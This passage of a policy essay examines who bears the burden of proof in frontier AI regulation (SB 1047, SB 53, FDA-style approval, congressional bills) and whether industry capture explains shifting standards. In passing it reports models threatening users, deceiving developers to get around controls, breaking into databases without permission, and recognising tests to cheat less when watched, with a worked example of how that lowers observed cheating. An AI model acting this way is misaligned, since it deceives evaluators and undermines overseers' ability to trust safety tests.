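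A bigger trial could settle the question, but its size depends on whether someone has to prove that the model helps or that it adds little. If the model adds 20 points, a trial with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that it helps. If the model adds nothing, a lab would need about 300 people in each group to have the same chance of showing that it adds less than 10 points, and about 1,200 in each group to show that it adds less than 5.

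### If the government must show harm

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models assess the risk of catastrophe and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, with outside auditors checking their work. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

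Newsom wrote that California couldn't afford to wait for a disaster. But his veto left labs with no new duties, so an official who thought a model was dangerous would have had to make the case under laws written for other purposes.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors made a more careful argument that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address them. They focused mainly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, and it is why the imaginary trial has a group with only the internet.

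If the government has to show harm, the imaginary model goes on sale, because the trial can't rule out that the model makes no difference. Officials may not even know about the trial, since the lab doesn't have to publish it. To prove harm, they would have to recruit about 180 people and get the lab to lend them the model. The lab has little reason to run the larger trial itself, because a clear result could block the release. America's 1976 chemicals law gave manufacturers the same reason not to test.

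Casper and his co-authors think this problem is general. They argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on catastrophes that have never happened.

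Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's old campaign for delay. They cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in it and wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." Casper and colleagues add that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. A version Bommasani's group published in 2025 does list company ties for several authors.

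The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. An argument isn't wrong because a tobacco company once used a similar one, and the evidence was also different. By 1965, doctors had large studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models cause catastrophes.

Their best point is that the case for waiting depends on the type of rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a rule that produces information.

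Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the US only one, a government institute to study AI. They consider the cost of registering a model practically negligible. That is probably right, but a serious outside assessment costs much more and can delay a release, so some process rules are closer to substantive rules than a requirement to print a nutrition label is.

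Bommasani's group is now close to this position, and perhaps always was. By July 2025, it was recommending that governments make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect good-faith outside researchers from legal action. It also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a government needs strong evidence of harm before it blocks a model.

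Some of the evidence that opponents of SB 1047 found missing has since emerged. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a 13-author report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. A government could now meet a fairly demanding standard of proof about hacking, though not about biological weapons. Waiting for harm works tolerably if the first incidents are small enough to learn from, but very badly if the first one kills thousands of people.

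### If labs must disclose their evidence

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law about transparency. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI labs, explain that the law covers developers who have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model. It is stricter for those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must:

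- publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, work with outsiders and protect their models from theft;
- follow that framework, or pay up to $1 million for each violation;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the state regular summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models;
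- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to Ziosi and her co-authors.

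SB 53 has been presented as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 lets labs design their own precautions, because the labs have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions so that officials can check it. Lawmakers can then use what officials learn when they write later laws.

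Under SB 53, the imaginary lab can still release its model, but it has to summarise its assessment and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Whether it needs stronger safeguards first depends on its framework. If the lab has promised such safeguards unless it can rule out that the model significantly helps novices, releasing the model without them breaks the law. If it has promised them only once it has found that the model significantly helps novices, the same release is legal. Anthropic's framework has used both approaches at different times. California has made these promises enforceable, but the lab still decides who bears the burden of proof.

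The fines may also be too small to change much. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly complains that technology companies often treat fines as a budget item. The threat of bad publicity probably matters more to a lab that is trying to attract customers and investors.

The incident rules also have a gap. They cover deaths and injuries from a loss of control, catastrophes, model thefts that lead to death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may fit none of these, though a disclosure law ought to produce this kind of early warning. Ziosi and her co-authors say California will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and develop better ways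 to evaluate models.

So far, California has done more to secure the "trust" part than the "verify" part. Officials who receive a summary of the imaginary trial can see that it was small, but SB 53 doesn't let them require the lab to run a bigger one. The state also competes with AI labs for people who could judge such evidence. One of the Carnegie report's authors now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

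### If labs must show safety first

Many people who want a stricter system ask for "an FDA for AI". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would involve. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm can take the next step.

The tests and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A firm tests more because the regulator demands more before a launch than the firm would demand of itself. The firm also has an incentive to behave well because it will have to bring its next product to the same regulator. This incentive should be even stronger for AI labs, which release new models every few months.

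Carpenter and Ezell argue that this system works for medicines because several conditions hold, and that frontier AI doesn't yet meet most of them.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule, which stays the same | Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new software, which may change its risks |
| Firms it can identify | Companies register drugs before human trials | The main developers are well known, but other firms modify and deploy their models |
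| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | No settled list of harms and no established signs of a coming catastrophe |
| A view of the testing | Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part | Labs do much of it in private |
| A way to catch unapproved products | Doctors and insurers mostly avoid them | Big training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power, but smaller or foreign ones may escape notice |

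Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, measuring the risk. A drug regulator can estimate how often a medicine damages the liver because many patients have taken it and doctors know what liver damage looks like. Testers of AI models mostly look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial regulators ran stress tests on banks and lenders before 2008 but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

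Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Regulators watch American banks far more closely, with more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022. By comparison, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million.

Some of these conditions have changed since Carpenter and Ezell's paper. METR's team inside Anthropic can now see much more of what that one lab does. But measurement has become harder in one respect, because models more often detect that they are being tested.

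Approval before release might also come too late. A medicine that the FDA rejects can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model, and the lab may already be using it for its own work. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether labs should need approval before a large training run.

They argue that none of this proves approval regulation is impossible. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials act against medicines already on sale but not block new ones. Regulators gained that power over the following decades as pharmacology and statistics improved. They also note that Europe, which once had looser drug rules, moved towards the stricter American model, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken standards. But they acknowledge that a government may not get decades to learn if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

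A report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was opaque and people knew little about how medicines worked. Companies later did the research because they couldn't sell their products without it. On this view, good tests for AI are lacking partly because none are required.

This is the best argument for putting the burden on labs, but the history is more complicated. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards depended on scientific advances that regulation didn't cause, including cancer researchers' work on phased trials. Even if the law makes a lab pay for a bigger trial, researchers may not know how to measure a model's ability to cause a catastrophe.

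The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval suits particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might do. It adds that regulators should ask for evidence of benefits as well as safety, since they can't weigh a risk against a benefit nobody has measured. A company could provide both for a chatbot that reads X-rays, but for a model that people use for almost everything, evidence of benefit would be as hard to define as evidence of harm.

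Opponents of approval emphasise the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, responds to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser. Hassett had said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. The article's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker for heart disease that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. It cites estimates that delays to such drugs cause thousands of deaths a year, and calls the patients who died waiting an "invisible graveyard". Like Henry Miller, the former FDA official, it argues that the fear of blame makes regulators too cautious.

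The article then warns that a medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and approve, while an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. That comparison exaggerates how long approval takes, because most of those years go on research and trials rather than the FDA's review. If a regulator delayed every model by six months, users would still have a model, but it would always be six months older. By contrast, many heart patients in the 1960s had no good substitute for propranolol. But six months is a big gap when models improve quickly, and the delay would affect medicine, software and everything else people use them for.

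Out of Control also objects that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford the paperwork, and that requiring a licence for software that produces text may be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. A law that applied only to the biggest developers would deal with much of the first problem, but the courts would have to decide the second.

Under an approval system, the imaginary model stays off the market. If the regulator allows an increase of at most 10 points in novices' success, the lab has to rule out a larger one, and its small trial can't rule out an increase of 49 points. The lab can pay for a trial with 600 people, or add safeguards and show that novices can't get around them. If the model is harmless, the public loses several months of its benefits. The regulator, not the lab, has to defend the choice of 10 points, which is partly a judgment about how much risk the public should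 bear.

### The proposals in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI are before Congress or circulating as drafts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in what a lab would have to show before releasing a model.

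| | Who tests | What a lab needs before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Revised version of a July bill; not law |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval | Just introduced in the Senate |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the labs | Compliance with government safety standards | Discussion draft |

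The FRONTIER Act is mainly about disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the first version on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis, calls that version "a visibility bill at heart". Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to report on its models and on incidents. Those that also had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.

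The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model if auditors found an imminent catastrophic risk, which they would have to report to the secretary within 72 hours. But Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way, points out that the bill didn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The imaginary model would probably go on sale, because an inconclusive trial doesn't establish an imminent catastrophic risk.

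Sexton wants either CAISI or licensed private auditors to make a mandatory decision before a model is released. He acknowledges that a government agency could be slow and that the White House could pressure it. He also acknowledges that private auditors would work for the labs that pay them and might approve whatever they review. In either case, he would raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year.

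The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the lab by requiring approval before it could release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed something similar in 2025, with compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before a model could go on sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

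It is less clear who bears the burden of proof under the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on November 19. Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Her statement and the requirement to meet government standards both put the burden on the lab. But the draft also lets the commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, which suggests that the government has to make the case for blocking it. For the imaginary model, the result would depend on whether the standards require the lab to rule out a dangerous level of help or only to test for it.

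The SAFE AI draft would also have government evaluators test a model before the lab deployed it even for its own staff, which addresses the worry that approval before release comes too late. It would let CAISI limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. But they object that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more before the main rules applied.

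In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to Politico's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

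The draft therefore leaves it to the government to prove that a model should be blocked, and the imaginary model would go on sale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic had reason to want a clear limit on the government's power after the Fable 5 shutdown in June. But a limit that requires proof of an imminent catastrophe would also protect a lab that had only poor evidence that its model was safe.

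In his November essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply even if lawmakers had not proved danger and the lab had a good test result, so there would be time to collect evidence without first deciding who bears the burden of proof. The idea is still an outline in an essay and has not been written as a bill.

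The states' laws would probably survive any of the three current bills, since none of them overrides stronger state rules. As recently as June, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and the July version of the FRONTIER Act still limited what states could do. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported that version, wanted uniform standards rather than a different set in each of 50 states (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Uniform rules are cheaper to follow, but Congress would have cut off California's experiment in its first year, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that strong uniformity gives up the chance to learn from different approaches.

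Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new task force on superintelligence, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could tell the imaginary lab that its trial was too small, but the lab can still release the model unless someone also decides what happens after such a finding.

Congress may not settle this question soon. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, which the Democrats will control.

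## Does industry capture explain how the standards have moved?

Standards for AI have moved in several directions since 2023, and industry capture is one possible reason. Many people suspect capture when a company drafts a law that would regulate it, as Anthropic did in 2026. There are at least three other possible reasons. Governments may have pushed for changes for political ends, labs and officials may have learned from better evidence, or tests may have become less informative as developers trained models to do well on them.

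Carpenter and Moss require anyone claiming capture to give a contestable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and prove that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they call weak evidence an open secret of research on capture. Studies of AI policy have begun to supply some evidence.

### How companies try to influence policy

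*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews from early 2024 about American AI policy. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

Agenda-setting was the channel mentioned most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider. Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, ten covered influence over academics, and nine covered companies' control of information, usually by withholding it. Some experts thought the labs' own safety frameworks set the agenda, because a lab that publishes its rules early gives legislators a ready-made model.

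Only one expert brought up Wagner's mechanism, in which firms overwhelm officials with more material than they can assess. A pesticide maker has to submit extensive data to an agency before it can sell its product. American AI labs had no such duty in 2024, so they had more to gain by withholding information than by overwhelming officials with it.

Most of the experts thought the industry had not captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that would keep out competitors. They named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to meet the condition about the public interest.

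These counts show which channels the experts had noticed, not how much each one mattered. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, and they showed them a list of mechanisms before asking which were relevant. The interviews also predate most of the laws that now apply to frontier models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is less cautious and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

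### Tests presented as standards

Agenda-setting can also work through tests, as *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) explains. A technical standard is usually an agreed way of doing something, developed by experts and approved by a recognised body. In most industries, people agree on the standard and then test products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that with AI the test comes first, and that companies and officials then talk about it as if it were the standard. But nobody has agreed that the test measures the right thing, and companies can choose whichever test suits them.

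A company that writes a test of whether its model is safe for children gains authority on child safety, a subject its engineers may know little about. Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning today's tests into formal standards would solve this, because doing so would give more weight to choices nobody has debated. They want experts on each harm, and the people it affects, to help decide what to measure before anyone builds the test.

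Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, add that companies gain by describing the science of testing in two ways. Calling the tests rigorous makes a lab's voluntary promise to act on the results look sufficient, while calling the science young makes binding rules look premature. Amodei made the second argument in 2024, when he wrote about SB 1047 that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge claim only that the tests may also help to keep regulation away, not that they are useless.

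The two descriptions are compatible, because a test can reliably show that a model can do something dangerous and still be too crude to write into law. The labs' frameworks also did not prevent regulation for long. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and the EU's code requires capability levels much like the labs' thresholds. So the labs probably set the agenda, but their voluntary rules became a basis for binding ones. Supporting Yew and Judge's stronger claim would require a case in which officials dropped a specific requirement because a lab's framework seemed to make it unnecessary.

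### What companies put in writing

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for industry's information advantage in public records. American agencies generally have to invite comments on proposed rules, and they often ask for information before proposing any. Tran and colleagues found 40 dockets (public files of these submissions) on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, files without readable text and near-copies from letter-writing campaigns.

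A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. About four in five of its extractions were correct when the researchers checked them against documents they had marked up by hand. The researchers adjusted for the length of each comment and for differences between organisations and between dockets. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources.

| Who commented | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length |
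|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Businesses | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, only ten of them businesses, accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

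Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to capture regulators through an information advantage. Their conclusion is fair, but their method could miss part of such an advantage. Wagner's theory is about the volume of information, but comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. They also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its data. Trade associations, which typically represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations. An agency may also learn more from one unpublished test result than from ten published articles.

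The study covers only documents submitted to a docket, so it would miss a company persuading an official in private. This is a serious gap for frontier models, because labs commented privately on the White House's testing framework and Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5 in private. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

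They also couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the dockets haven't produced a rule. The effect may often be small. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### People who change employers

Companies can also hire the people who advise on policy or make it. The Carnegie report on California's law provides a small sample of job moves among such people. Ziosi and 12 co-authors wrote it with five advisers, and footnotes give a new employer for six of the 18. One each went to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, two authors joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and Ziosi moved from a university research group to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Kevin Wei, who led the interview study of capture, is also one of the report's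 authors.

The list shows how a small group of experts can advise a state, work for its government and work for the companies it regulates. It doesn't show why anyone moved or whether moving affected what they wrote, and one report's contributors aren't a fair sample of the field.

The experts in the interview study disagreed about whether such moves already mattered, but some expected more of them once regulation arrived. Researchers could test whether they matter by following officials for several years and comparing the decisions of those who later joined labs with the decisions of colleagues who didn't. Banning such moves would have a drawback, because governments need people who understand the technology.

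### Does any episode meet the conditions for capture?

Much of the change in AI standards can't be capture in the strict sense, because no regulator took part. Anthropic, for example, wrote its own promise to pause and later removed it, which may have been self-serving.

The veto of SB 1047 is a better candidate for an example of capture. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the government's reliance on industry expertise for voluntary testing with how hard much of the industry fought even this narrow bill. This is good evidence of the industry's intent and effort, but showing that the veto went against the public interest is harder. Carpenter's suggestion that statutes could stand in for that interest doesn't help, because an elected legislature passed the bill and an elected governor rejected it. Members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so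 it is uncertain how much the industry was responsible for the veto.

The clearest example of labs getting what they asked for is the White House framework's rule on A/B tests. But the request may have been reasonable, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it favours the labs overall. EU drafters dropped a quota of engineering hours that companies had opposed, but they also made the rules on outside evaluation firmer.

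Capture also has to be consistent or repeated, but the export controls on Fable 5 hurt one of the most influential labs. Weak capture is still possible, since companies may have softened particular rules that remain useful to the public. The records that could show it, such as meeting logs and the labs' comments on successive drafts, are mostly private.

### Pressure from governments

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safeguards will make their countries more secure by helping them dominate AI. American policy in 2025 fits this description. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as "pro-innovation, pro-science", as Abdu and Jacobs note.

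The pressure may have reached Europe too. On February 11, 2025, the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for people suing over harm from AI. US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked regulation at a summit in Paris, and Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether the Commission was following an American agenda. The timing is suggestive, but the Commission had probably prepared most of its plans before the speech. Two months later, the US mission to the EU pressed the Commission not to adopt the code of practice as drafted, and the Commission published the final code anyway.

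Political pressure does not always loosen standards, either. In June 2026, the administration forced Fable 5 offline, even though it had earlier removed "safety" from its institute's name. Rivalry with China can justify loosening or tightening standards, since officials may want American labs to move faster and also want to keep China from getting the best models. Abiri's argument explains why a government might remove safeguards, but not why it would recall a product.

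Political pressure is also hard to separate from capture. The experts in the interview study said that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. An official who then weakens a rule for that reason may have taken the idea from a company or may already have believed it. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the official thought before hearing from the company.

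### Learning from better evidence

Labs often say they changed a standard because they had learned something. This is most believable when the change leaves the lab worse off or when the lab publishes the evidence. Anthropic's decision to test less often fits this explanation fairly well, because it published its lapses under the old schedule and its reasons for the change.

Learning doesn't explain why Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which it justified by what its competitors might do.

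Many cases are ambiguous because a lab can learn something true but act on it only when convenient. For example, Anthropic's argument for excluding sophisticated insiders from its security requirements was sensible, but it came just before the company had to meet those requirements. To judge such a change, outsiders would need to know how close the lab's models were to a threshold when the lab revised it. A lab could also state in advance which results would lead it to tighten a threshold and which would lead it to loosen one. If it then loosened thresholds only when its models approached them, regardless of the results, learning would be a poor explanation for the changes.

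### Tests that wear out

A standard can also weaken while its wording stays the same, if the test behind it stops measuring what it used to. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start to work on the measure instead of the goal behind it.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. OpenAI disclosed that this happened with GPT-4. Developers can also train a model to do well on a type of test, or the model can recognise a test and behave differently. Gasser and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. They add that an AI model may do something similar without anyone telling it to.

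The claim that models adapt while evaluators are testing them is overstated. Taking a test doesn't normally retrain a model. Most adaptation happens when a developer trains the next version, so developers can slow it by keeping tests out of training.

This can lower a standard. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will see it cheat on 8% of them. If its successor has the same habits but recognises 60% of tests, they will see it cheat on 4%. A lab with a limit of 5% would hold back the old model and release the new one, although the two behave identically in ordinary use.

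The essay's examples of leaked questions are old and come from general benchmarks, on which labs want high scores. On a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a lab has reason to prefer a low score. A test of that kind that was no longer reliable would therefore produce misleadingly low scores, which are easy to mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

Labs also abandon tests that have become too easy for their models. Anthropic did this with its older tests of AI research ability, which may have been accurate. Whatever the reason for dropping a test, the lab needs other evidence, and the loss of the test doesn't explain what the lab does next. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that its models would help someone make a biological weapon, it added safeguards. For AI research, it relied more on its staff's judgment.

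Gasser and colleagues propose sunset clauses, under which a test would lapse after a set time unless someone showed that it still worked. This would stop labs from relying on passing outdated tests, but regulators would have to decide what happens if a test lapses before anyone has replaced it. If labs could then release models without that test, the clause would loosen the standard.

To detect wear, Gasser and colleagues suggest watching for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and test gains that don't appear in real use. Checking for the last of these requires monitoring after release, and they cite a March 2026 report by the US standards institute that found such monitoring lags well behind pre-release testing.

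### Comparing the explanations

| Episode | Capture | Political pressure | Learning | Worn-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Possible, but people dispute where the public interest lay | Possible, since members of Congress opposed the bill | Weak, since he asked for evidence but had little that was new | Doesn't fit |
| Anthropic tests less often, October 2024 | No regulator to capture | No sign of it | Fits | Doesn't fit |
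| EU drafters drop the quota of engineering hours, 2025 | Possible, but others may have asked for the same change | Possible | Possible | Doesn't fit |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | No regulator to capture | Partly, since it cited a lack of effective regulation | Doesn't fit | Partly, since danger had become harder to rule out |
| The US government forces Fable 5 offline, June 2026 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Partly, since officials had just heard of a jailbreak | Doesn't fit |
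| Anthropic relies on staff judgment about AI research, 2026 | No regulator to capture | No sign of it | Partly | Fits, if it includes tests that models have outgrown |

Capture may have occurred in two of these episodes, the veto of SB 1047 and the EU drafters' decision on engineering hours, but it has not been proven in either. Worn-out tests and learning are better explanations for why labs replaced particular tests, and political pressure is the best explanation for the abrupt action against Fable 5.

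Commercial competition explains the end of Anthropic's promise to pause better than the other explanations do. A lab that fears losing its place to a less careful rival has a reason to relax its rules even if no official is involved and its tests work perfectly. The other explanations may still have contributed. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer easily rule out one of the abilities its policy treated as dangerous, its rivals were releasing powerful models, and no law required it to keep the promise. Anthropic might have kept the promise if one of these conditions had been different, but the published record doesn't show which one.
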